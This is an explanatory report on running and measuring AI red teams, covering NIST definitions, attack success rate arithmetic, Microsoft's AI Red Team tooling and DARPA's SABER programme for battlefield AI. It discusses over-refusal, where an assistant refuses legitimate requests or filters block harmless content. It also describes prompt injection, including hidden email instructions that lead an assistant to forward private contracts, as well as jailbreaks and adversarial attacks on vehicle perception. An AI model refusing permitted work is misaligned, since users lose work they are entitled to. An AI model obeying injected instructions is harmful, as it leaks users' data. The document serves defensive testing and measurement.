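# Building AI red teams at scale and measuring the resilience they deliver

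## Red-team operations, attack success rates and resilience

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix its weaknesses before a hostile attacker exploits them. AI red teams attack chatbots, the language models behind them, and agents, which are programs that let a model read files, browse the web or send messages on a user's behalf. The team tries to make the system do what its makers meant to prevent, records what worked, and reports the weaknesses to whoever can fix them.

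Companies and governments now run AI red teams as standing programmes, and many publish a figure for the result, usually the share of attacks that succeeded. Whether a fall in this figure is progress depends on how the team attacked and who counted the successes. It also depends on what happened after the successful attacks, which the figure doesn't measure.

### Red teaming, penetration testing and benchmarking

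The usual starting point is a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *red team* entry in NIST's online glossary describes a team that has permission to attack an organisation's defences as a likely adversary would. The team aims to improve those defences by demonstrating, in an operational environment, what a successful attack leads to and what works for the defenders (the "blue team").

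NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* separately and more loosely, as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. This definition doesn't require testers to imitate a particular attacker or to face a blue team, so two weeks of organised fault-finding on an unreleased model would count.

Penetration testing is narrower than red-teaming. The definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry share the idea of trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies work from, describes a standard method in which testers study the system with full knowledge of it, list the likely vulnerabilities, then test which ones an attacker could exploit. A red-team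 exercise extends this to the organisation around the system. Testers may email or telephone staff, and they also learn whether the defenders respond. For example, a penetration tester might check whether someone can get past the login of a company's email software, while a red team would check whether an outsider can steal a contract by any route and whether anyone would notice.

A benchmark is a fixed list of test items that evaluators run in the same way on every model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account by Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) say that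 benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find harms that nobody had listed.

The two methods can also give different results for the same product. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested small applications with both prepared prompts and human red teamers, and gave example scores for how invalid or unreliable the output was, with 10 the worst. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the prepared prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, while a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.39. The travel planner had only five prepared prompts and the meal planner eight, so the exact gaps mean little, but a short fixed list can evidently err in either direction.

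### One operation, from scope to retest

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to give its staff a language-model assistant that can read and summarise a user's inbox, and draft and send replies. A red team of four has three weeks to test it.

The team begins by agreeing on what it may attack and what is off limits. NIST calls this agreement the rules of engagement and wants all parties to accept it before testing starts. Here the assistant, its filters and its connection to the mail server are in scope. Real mailboxes are off limits, so the team fills test accounts with made-up mail. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise choosing targets by working backwards from the harm. For this product, the main harms are private mail leaving the company, mail going out in the user's name, and users following false links. Testing whether the model will write offensive text is a lower priority.

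The next step is to write a threat model, a description of who attacks, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. Microsoft's team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. The team plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident as well as hostile actors. The invented operation has two hostile actors. One is an outsider who wants a copy of a contract, can only send the user email, and has a few days and no special training. The other is an employee who wants the assistant to write something that company rules forbid.

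The employee needs a jailbreak, which is a user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Most jailbreaks work on only a few requests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so it is more useful to an attacker.

An outside attacker has to hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. NIST (2025) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and CAISI also calls it agent hijacking. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Anyone who controls the data can therefore give the model instructions without interacting directly with the application, and the victim is often the user. In one of NIST's examples, the model in an email program forwards messages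 to an attacker's inbox.

The red team then decides how much access it will have. The outsider in the threat model sees only whether a reply arrives. The red team may also get the logs, the developer's written instructions to the model, or a switch that turns off the filters one at a time. Extra access helps the team find flaws faster, but the results then apply to an attacker with more access than the outsider, and the team has to state this in its report.

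Red-team members first try attacks by hand. Software then varies and repeats the promising ones, because the same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. For example, a team might write down 50 goals, such as getting the model to forward a contract or hide a warning, and try each one 20 times, for 1,000 attacks in all.

A person, a rule or another model has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The mail log shows whether the contract was sent outside the organization, but judging whether a summary was misleading is harder. People are sometimes unsure. Before calibration, annotators in NIST's pilot were asked whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times.

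The report lists each finding with the steps to reproduce it, how often it worked and what it would cost the company. Other teams usually make the repairs. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. NIST's catalogue links findings to fixes through a "plan of action and milestones", a running record of each known weakness and the planned remedy. In one Microsoft case, a video-processing service relied on an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal resources. The service's developers updated the component, which closed the hole, and also moved it into an isolated environment so that an attacker who exploited another flaw in it could not reach those resources.

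The last step is a retest in two parts. First, the team reruns the original 1,000 attacks unchanged, as a static test set. In this invented case, 2 now succeed, down from 30. Then adaptive attackers, who know about the repair and change their attacks in response to the defence they meet, make 1,000 new attempts, and 25 succeed. The repair stopped little beyond the attacks the team had already found. CAISI explains that testers must probe a new system's own weaknesses because real attackers can. Microsoft's team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair break-fix cycles, and warns that a fix can introduce new risks.

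### The attack success rate

The figure that most programmes report is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

In the first round above, 30 successes in 1,000 attempts give an ASR of 3%. Suppose those 30 successes fell on 12 of the 50 goals. If a goal counts as lost once any of its 20 tries works, the ASR is 12 in 50, or 24%. Both figures are correct, but they use different attempt budgets, the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal before the defense counts as having held.

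Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI testing, treats any observed attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. Three choices determine that probability: what counts as success, which goals the attacker draws from, and the conditions of the attack. If any of these is missing, a published ASR is hard to interpret and even harder to compare with another.

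The effect of the attempt budget follows from elementary probability. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with an ASR of 1% is fairly safe from a scammer who can send only one email, but rather unsafe from one who can send a hundred. With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is just under 10% for ten tries and about 98% for 392 tries, the example used in the Stanford chapter.

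Independence is a strong assumption, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may do better on later tries. An alert defender may also block the sender after the fifth try, so the other 95 never happen. And p differs from target to target. With the invented operation's 3% and 20 tries per goal, the formula predicts that the red team will reach 46% of its goals. It reached only 24%, because its successes clustered on a few easy goals and it never reached the other 38. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same pattern in published attack data, where the chance of success on a single request rises quickly with more tries, but the average over many requests rises much more slowly because many of them have almost no chance on any one try. The formula is safest to use for a single target whose p the team has measured.

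A faulty judge also distorts the attack success rate (ASR), and the distortion is greatest when true successes are rare. The expected ASR is the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose 3% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of failures. The reported ASR is then 0.90 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or about 7.6%, and most of it is false alarms.

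### Robustness and resilience

A low attack success rate, if measured honestly, is evidence of robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving correctly under attack. Many AI reports call this resilience, but NIST uses that term more broadly.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of an AI Risk Management Framework that the agency is now revising, calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or if it can keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. It also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function afterwards. NIST's 2021 cyber-resiliency guidance is more systematic and defines resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity. Anticipating means staying prepared, and red teaming is one way to do that. Withstanding means keeping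 essential functions going during an attack, recovering means restoring them, and adapting means changing the system or the organisation as threats change.

The guidance assumes that some attackers will get in and may stay for months or years before anyone finds them. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ron Ross of NIST compared the approach to a house where burglars get through the front door but find a vault or a safe in every room. For an email assistant, the safe might be a rule that nothing goes to an outside address until the user approves it. NIST's taxonomy similarly suggests designing systems on the assumption that injections will sometimes work, for example by splitting a task between models with different permissions. If the judge counts every obeyed injection as a success, such a design can prevent most of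 the harm without lowering the ASR.

A lower ASR can also come with a larger leak. Suppose one version of the assistant has an ASR of 3% but can open only the current message. A thousand attacks then leak 30 messages. A second version has an ASR of 1% but can search the whole mailbox of 5,000 messages. The same thousand attacks succeed ten times and can leak 50,000 messages.

ASR therefore helps measure whether a system withstands attacks, but not whether it recovers or adapts. It measures withstanding only in part, because NIST's test is whether the essential work continues. An assistant that refuses to read any email from outside the company will resist every injection sent that way, but it will also be useless. Stronger defences often lead systems to refuse legitimate requests, a problem known as over-refusal. NIST's pilot accounted for this by counting a violation when a system withheld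 permitted information, as well as when it released prohibited information.

Conventional security teams have measures for the rest. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in 2026, rejects counts of operations run or bugs found because neither shows whether the defence is improving. Adobe's security red team times the defenders instead. Time to detection runs from the action that should raise an alarm to the alert that reaches a responder. Time to containment runs from the alert until the attacker can do nothing further, and time to eviction ends when every foothold is gone. Adobe also rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, since faster detection may only mean clumsier attacks. Adobe has published the method but not its own results. The method concerns intrusions into corporate networks, so an AI team would have to adapt it, perhaps as follows.

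| Part of resilience | Measure | Count for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand | Attack success rate, reported with over-refusal | Attacks that worked ÷ attacks tried; legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests made |
| Limit damage | Time to detect | Hours from the assistant's first harmful act to an alert that a person sees |
| Limit damage | Damage per successful attack | Messages leaked or wrongly sent ÷ successful attacks |
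| Recover | Time to repair | Days from the red team's report to a working fix in every user's copy |
| Adapt | Share of repaired flaws that return | Repaired flaws that work again in a later version ÷ repaired flaws retested |

The last row matters more for AI than for most software because developers often retrain and replace models, and a fix made by training the old model may not carry over to the new one. A team can tell whether it did only if it keeps its old findings and reruns them.

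Most of these measures need attacks that succeed. An operation with two successes instead of thirty gives the team few chances to measure how long detection takes, so the better a system resists attack, the less the team can learn about detection and recovery from an ordinary operation. The company can get around this by starting some exercises with the red team already in control of the assistant, for an afternoon for example, and waiting to see who notices.

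## Microsoft's central AI red team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 as an offshoot of its existing red teams. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first looked for ordinary security holes and tried to fool older machine-learning models, and in 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, Microsoft built language models into a growing range of products, including Bing Chat, which it released in February 2023. The team then had far more products to test, and each could fail in more ways because models now handled images and sound and some could act on a user's behalf.

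Microsoft has explained in some detail how it copes with this growth. The team runs more operations, product engineers and software do more of the routine testing, and outsiders supply expertise the company lacks. Microsoft has published much less about whether its products have become harder to attack.

### What the operation counts measure

Microsoft has published three counts of the team's operations, and they are easy to misread side by side.

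| Period | Operations | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to October 2024 | More than 80 | Over 100 generative AI products |
| Calendar year 2024 | 67 | Copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) and models |
| Calendar year 2025 | More than 100 | Novel, high-impact technologies and risks |

The figure of 80, from the January 2025 paper, is a running total over almost four years. The other two figures are annual. The 67 comes from Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the 100 from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which describes it as 1.5 times the previous year's figure. This is consistent with the 67, since 1.5 × 67 is just over 100.

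The running total and the 2024 figure overlap. If the team spread its work evenly over 2024, about 56 of that year's 67 operations took place by the end of October. That leaves about 25 of the running total for 2021 through 2023, so the steepest growth probably came in 2024, a year before the increase that Microsoft reports. This estimate assumes that both documents count operations the same way.

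An operation is also a loosely defined unit. Some operations covered several products, and Microsoft does not give a typical length, team size or number of attacks with its counts. Testing a small model for a few days and testing an agent for two months would each count as one operation.

SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the paper's breakdown of the products tested as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three quarters were applications built around a model. An attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and the product may have vulnerabilities unrelated to the model. Testing the model alone would have missed the outdated component in Microsoft's video-processing service.

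### A threat model without an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of their five case studies with the same set of fields, which they call a threat model ontology. One of the cases is a test of a text-to-image generator for gender bias.

The *system* is the image generator, and the *actor* is an average user who means no harm. A *tactic* is a stage of an attack, and a *technique* is a way of carrying it out. In this case, the single tactic and technique amount to using the model through its normal interface. The *procedure* lists the steps so that others can repeat them. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and manually labelled the gender of the people in the pictures. The *weakness* is bias in the model, and the *impact* is pictures that may reinforce stereotypes.

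Where possible, the team names tactics and techniques using two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional intrusions and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI. Shared names let the team compare an operation on a chatbot with one on a video service.

An attack success rate would make little sense for the image generator, because nobody attacked it and a single picture of a male boss isn't a failure. The result is a proportion over many pictures, and somebody has to decide which proportion is acceptable. The paper shows four sample pictures but gives no tally. A single success rate for all the team's work would have to leave out such cases, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user runs into it than when an attacker forces the model to produce it.

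### Work that still needs people

Several of the paper's eight lessons are about how to divide work between people and software. The team leaves standard safety benchmarks to other groups at Microsoft and works on harms that are new or specific to one product. For example, as models became more persuasive, the team built a working prototype of an automated scam that could hold a spoken conversation, to show what a criminal might do with such a model.

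By then there were too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team wrote PyRIT, a toolkit it released as open-source software in February 2024. PyRIT contains collections of prompts, programs that rewrite them, automated attack strategies and scorers for the replies. Once testers have chosen a goal, they can use PyRIT to try many more approaches than they could manually, and to repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. The paper credits PyRIT with a major shift away from manual probing, but doesn't report how much time the toolkit saved or how many flaws it found that people would have missed. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could use the same functions.

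The team also saves effort by skipping tests that cannot succeed. A small model may be unable to interpret a disguised instruction that a larger one would follow, so trying that disguise on the small model wastes time.

Automated judging works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. The team found it less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and brought in subject experts to assess the replies in several operations. A non-specialist may struggle to tell a plausible but useless answer about a pathogen from a dangerous one. An organisation that automates its attacks may therefore be limited by how quickly experts can judge the replies.

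People also have to decide what counts as harm in a given language or situation. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages are widely written, and the team says more research is needed on languages with less training text.

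In other operations, testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers, who see a lot of disturbing material, need to be able to step away from it and get mental-health support. This limits how far a team can scale up the work by giving each person more of it.

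### Who tests what

Most testing at Microsoft happens outside the central team. Under the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, product teams run baseline evaluations of their own systems and take further steps if they find higher risks. They also do their own red teaming before release, using tools and guidance from the specialists.

The central team tests the novel and high-impact systems. In 2024 these included every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets business customers use OpenAI's models, and every release in Microsoft's Phi family. The team is independent of the product teams, so the people who want to ship a product aren't the only ones looking for its flaws. But this independence doesn't give it a veto, and the product teams still develop the fixes.

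Microsoft says in its 2026 report that over the previous year it worked with ten firms that have general AI risk and red-teaming skills, and with eight specialist firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft argues that governments should be involved because they have national-security expertise that no company can supply alone.

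Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars inside a company's Microsoft 365 account, shows how the AI Red Team works with other groups. The red team and the office that reviews sensitive uses identified the main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it must ask before sending or changing anything unless the user's initial instructions gave permission. These limits reduce the damage from a successful injection. Advance permission weakens them somewhat, because a user who approves a broad task at the start may not see a harmful step later.

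Microsoft says the evaluations of Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" but does not give a rate or a baseline.

Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Its central AI red team ran about 100 operations in 2025, or roughly one for every 25 reviews. This ratio gives only a sense of scale. It does not mean that the red team tested 4% of Microsoft's releases, because the two periods share just six months, a review may concern a single feature, and an operation may cover several products.

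Still, 100 operations a year is about two a week, compared with about 48 reviews a week. The central team can hardly examine most releases in depth, so much depends on how Microsoft identifies the risky ones. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this sorting but gives no error rate. If the questions miss a risk, a product that needs testing by expert attackers may get only the routine checks.

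### Turning findings into tests and grades

An injection that works against one agent often works against another with small changes, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*. But such lessons tended to stay in the report of the operation that produced them. Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 to spread them. It builds on PyRIT, which helps security researchers find new flaws in finished systems, but is meant for engineers who are still building theirs.

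An engineer writes a test for a finding, such as an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a document. The test sets up the situation, lets the agent act, and checks which tools it used and what happened as a result. It runs with the product's other automated tests whenever someone changes the agent. The engineers own the test and treat a failure like any other bug, so they don't have to wait for the red team to come back. These tests would supply the last measure in the table for the email assistant, the share of repaired flaws that return.

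Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft's example threshold is 80%, which is lenient for a serious attack. If an agent has an 80% chance of behaving safely in each independent run, it has about an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

A pass is also less reliable when the test has few runs. If an agent must be safe in eight of ten runs, one whose true safety rate is only 70% will still pass about 38% of the time. A team that treats each pass as proof of a fix will therefore sometimes be wrong. More runs would reduce that error while keeping the standard at 80%.

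RAMPART can also generate variations of an attack, which makes it harder to pass than a static test set. Its coverage is most mature for prompt injection, and its tests still start from threats somebody has thought of. In the invented email operation, the old attacks almost stopped working after the repair, but new ones still got through. A system could pass every RAMPART test and still have the same problem. The announcement gives no figures for how many Microsoft products use RAMPART or how many returning flaws it has caught.

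ASSERT, released in June 2026, starts from a written policy instead of a finding. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how the tool turns the policy into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, generates test cases from the list, runs them on the agent, and has a model judge the results. The judge has to cite the rule and the action behind each verdict. In Microsoft's example of a travel-planning agent, five scenarios produced 60% policy violations and 40% over-refusal. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate a rate, but the example shows why the two need separate scores, since a developer who looked only at violations could reduce them by making the agent refuse more.

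Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house generator on five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also separated strong systems from weak ones more than four times as well. These are gains in test quality, and Microsoft doesn't claim that they made a product safer.

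ASSERT's judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80% to 90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with each other in about 90%. That is respectable, but when violations are rare, false alarms can still outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of a faulty judge. Microsoft warns that model judges can be unreliable on subtle or specialised rules, and advises developers to examine individual failures before trusting the totals.

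Microsoft grades how serious a failure is on a severity scale known as a bug bar. A grade can reflect damage that a pass rate leaves out, such as whether an attack exposes one message or a whole mailbox. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early supplement for machine-learning flaws, and one co-author, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, now leads the AI Red Team. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) then added AI categories to the company's main scale, which now covers harmful content as well as security. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, uses the scale to decide how severe each one is, and Microsoft says that it also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

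The response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3% as information disclosure and 13% as harm derived from AI. This breakdown is by type of impact, so it doesn't show how many cases were severe. It also covers reports to the centre rather than the red team's own findings.

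### The External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts, which are gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join the company's own operations. Microsoft's stated reason is that some failures are hard to find without knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field, and no internal team has all of that knowledge.

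The gifts are unrestricted. Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products or fixed deliverables. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) reports the same amount for Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. A gift of $25,000 can pay for some computing or part of a student's time, but not a standing team of testers.

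The lack of conditions protects the labs' independence, but it also means the money doesn't buy Microsoft any testing, and a lab may spend its gift on questions unrelated to Microsoft's products. Unlike the gifts, the specialist network could add to the red team's capacity, because its members would take part in operations. Microsoft was still building the network at the time of the announcement and didn't say how many people had joined, how it would pay them or how much access they would get. Access matters because a regional expert with two weeks to study a system and its logs will probably find more than one with an afternoon to test the public version.

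### No published success rates or repair times

Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor the accounts of red teaming in the 2025 and 2026 transparency reports give attack success rates for successive versions of a product or the time from a finding to its repair. Even if outsiders had these success rates, they would need to interpret them carefully, because Microsoft's own researchers have criticised common red-teaming metrics.

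Some of the published results don't include a rate. For the image generator MAI-Image-2, Microsoft reviewed more than 2,000 pictures by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Without the exact number, readers can't compare this model with the next one. While testing the previous version, the team made a filter stricter to protect children and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft doesn't say how many, so the rate of over-refusal is also unknown.

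The paper does suggest a standard for progress. It says that no system is likely to become unbreakable, and that the goal of security work is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. It describes most models as cheap to jailbreak at the time of writing. Outsiders could check for improvement if Microsoft published the hours of skilled work its red team needed to break each version of a product, but the paper reports no such figures.

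One incident in the 2026 report gives more evidence about detection and recovery. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected entry in a customer's audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation, and repaired the log. The backup records let Microsoft investigate after the first safeguard had failed, which is part of what NIST means by resilience. But outsiders found the flaw, and Microsoft doesn't say how long it had existed or how long the repair took.

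The growth from 67 operations to more than 100 measures effort. Outsiders can't tell whether each operation now finds fewer serious flaws, how many flaws Microsoft repairs, or how often repaired flaws return. They also can't tell whether products that the central team attacked later have fewer incidents than those that only their own developers tested. That comparison would have to account for the central team taking the riskier products. Microsoft has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but publishing a yearly count of serious findings and the median time to fix them would help attackers very little.

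## DARPA's red team for military AI

Microsoft has published how many operations its red team runs, but little about what they achieve. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set numerical targets for an AI red team before hiring one. According to its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA wants to build a team that the rest of the military can copy, and to make it 40% more effective over each of two nine-month exercises.

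SABER tests self-driving off-road ground vehicles and autonomous rotary-wing drones, not chatbots. Its red team attacks the AI that interprets their sensor data and so guides their movements. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who was SABER's programme manager at its launch, said that industry was red teaming language models and other generative AI, but not the older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield systems.

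### From the laboratory to the field

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI model's input can manipulate the model, according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*. Most later demonstrations have given the attacker advantages that a battlefield opponent would seldom have. The attacker often has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can feed data straight into the model. The attack may also need to succeed on only one chosen image. A camera on a moving vehicle captures an object from many distances and angles, in changing light and weather, so an attack that fools the model in one frame may fail in the next. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks can work, and says nobody knows how close they come to it in practice.

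This uncertainty could lead commanders to take the laboratory results at face value and reject useful AI, a risk that DARPA mentions, or to dismiss the results and send vulnerable machines into combat. Testing a model alone can also understate the danger, because an opponent might attack the sensors, the stored training data or the links between components. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

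DARPA's alternative is to test a system in conditions that closely match those it will face in use, with a red team playing the adversary. The US military has established procedures for this kind of operational testing in cybersecurity but not for attacks on AI. In slides for bidders, Bastian (2025) lists what is missing: adequate tools, tested ways of combining attacks, a suitable test range, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

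The attackers in SABER start without passwords, pre-installed back doors or copies of the model. They can use four categories of attack: physical changes to the surroundings, attacks that exploit the model's own weaknesses, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare, which can interfere with sensors. Every attack has to work through the AI. Attackers may corrupt what a vehicle perceives so that it steers badly, but they may not take over the steering directly, because that would reveal an ordinary security hole, which the military already has procedures to look for.

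DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. If the team ran the same attack at each level, DARPA could see how much the attack's success depended on access, a question the laboratory studies left open. An average over all the levels would be much less useful because it would not describe any particular opponent.

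SABER's approach resembles what Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) recommend for AI red teams generally in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and should borrow its methods, including realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement.

### Who builds the tools and who attacks

SABER divides the work among four groups. Several contractors find or develop attack techniques, and another contractor, the integrator, combines these into a single toolkit. Existing government research teams lend their vehicles and drones and support the experiments. A government team then plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses their effect. Its members may come from national laboratories, government-sponsored research centres and agencies.

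The contractors attend the exercises as part of the red team, but the government team uses their tools. This arrangement tests whether an attack still works when someone other than its inventor carries it out. It also keeps the skill in government after the contracts end. A drawback is that the attackers also design the exercise and evaluate the result. Measuring a vehicle's average speed takes less judgement than rating how harmful a chatbot's reply is, but the team could still affect the score by how it chooses the route or counts costs.

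DARPA plans to scale up more through tools than through people. Bastian's slides describe the goal as a software agent that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which techniques to try on it. A small team could then assess more systems. When a bidder asked about crowdsourced testers, DARPA replied that the red-teaming would happen on site, which makes distributed work difficult.

Security rules narrow the pool of people further. Everyone in the exercises needs at least a SECRET clearance. Each lead contractor must be a US organisation with three or more cleared US citizens in key management posts, and must plan to have enough cleared sites within 90 days of the award. Permanent residents can do some of the unclassified research. Microsoft, by contrast, looks abroad for testers who know a particular language or region. Contractors also need DARPA's approval before they publish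 anything about their work, so outsiders may see only part of the results.

Three awards are public:

| Contractor | Value | What the public record says about the work |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 | Techniques and tools to assess battlefield AI |
| Lockheed Martin | $4,699,075 | No detail beyond the programme's name |
| Kitware | $4 million | Physical-world attack techniques, software and field tests |

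The BAE figure comes from HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE030* (2026), and the Lockheed Martin figure comes from its record *HR001126CE029* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced its award in May and named Scientific Systems Company as a partner. None of the three documents identifies the integrator.

Together the contracts are worth about $12.6 million over two years, or roughly $1.6 million for each of the eight weeks that the red team will spend attacking. The weekly figure includes the cost of tools that the military can reuse, but it leaves out the government team, the system owners and any awards that aren't public. HigherGov estimates that the BAE contract supports an average of nine full-time staff and the Lockheed Martin contract eleven. Both companies will recover their costs and receive a fixed fee. DARPA could set a target for the red team's effectiveness,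 but the official notice of the BAE award, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), explains that the research is too uncertain for a fixed price and that "limited or no historical data" exist for estimating the effort.

### Two exercises and a late start

SABER runs for 24 months. The red team first attacks ground vehicles and tries to lower their average speed on the way to a goal. It then attacks drones and tries to make them fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise includes four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the other three.

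The programme started late. In March 2025 DARPA told bidders to plan for an early November start. In April it moved the proposal deadline from 6 May to 3 June, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). The BAE and Lockheed Martin contracts run from 1 February 2026, and the schedule below counts from that date.

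| Stage | Programme months | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February to May 2026 |
| Ground-vehicle exercise | 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Drone exercise | 14–22 | March to November 2027 |
| Wrap-up | 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

On this schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. As of early December, DARPA had published no revised timetable and no results from these experiments, not even the baseline, so it is unknown whether the red team has met its first two targets.

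### How DARPA scores the red team

The targets use a metric called ARTE, short for AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 16 km/h, P is 0.8. T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost of doing so, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC add up to one and set how much each part matters. Attackers want P, T and C to be small, so taking the reciprocal gives better attackers a higher score. The lowest possible score is 1.

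The red team should raise its baseline score by 10% in the third month of each exercise, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost after seeing the baseline results, and it may change the weights between exercises. The same score may therefore mean different things against vehicles and against drones.

Suppose each weight is one third and the baseline attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.633, so ARTE is 1/0.633, or about 1.58. If by the ninth month the team has halved both time and cost but still slows the vehicle only to 16 km/h, the average falls to (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.25)/3 = 0.45 and ARTE rises to 2.22. This 41% gain is enough to meet the final target, although the attack does no more damage than before.

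The team would have to bring P down to about 0.26 to reach the same target through damage alone, with time and cost unchanged. The vehicle would then average about 5 km/h. A commander would want to know which of the two improvements had occurred, but the ARTE score would be nearly the same for both.

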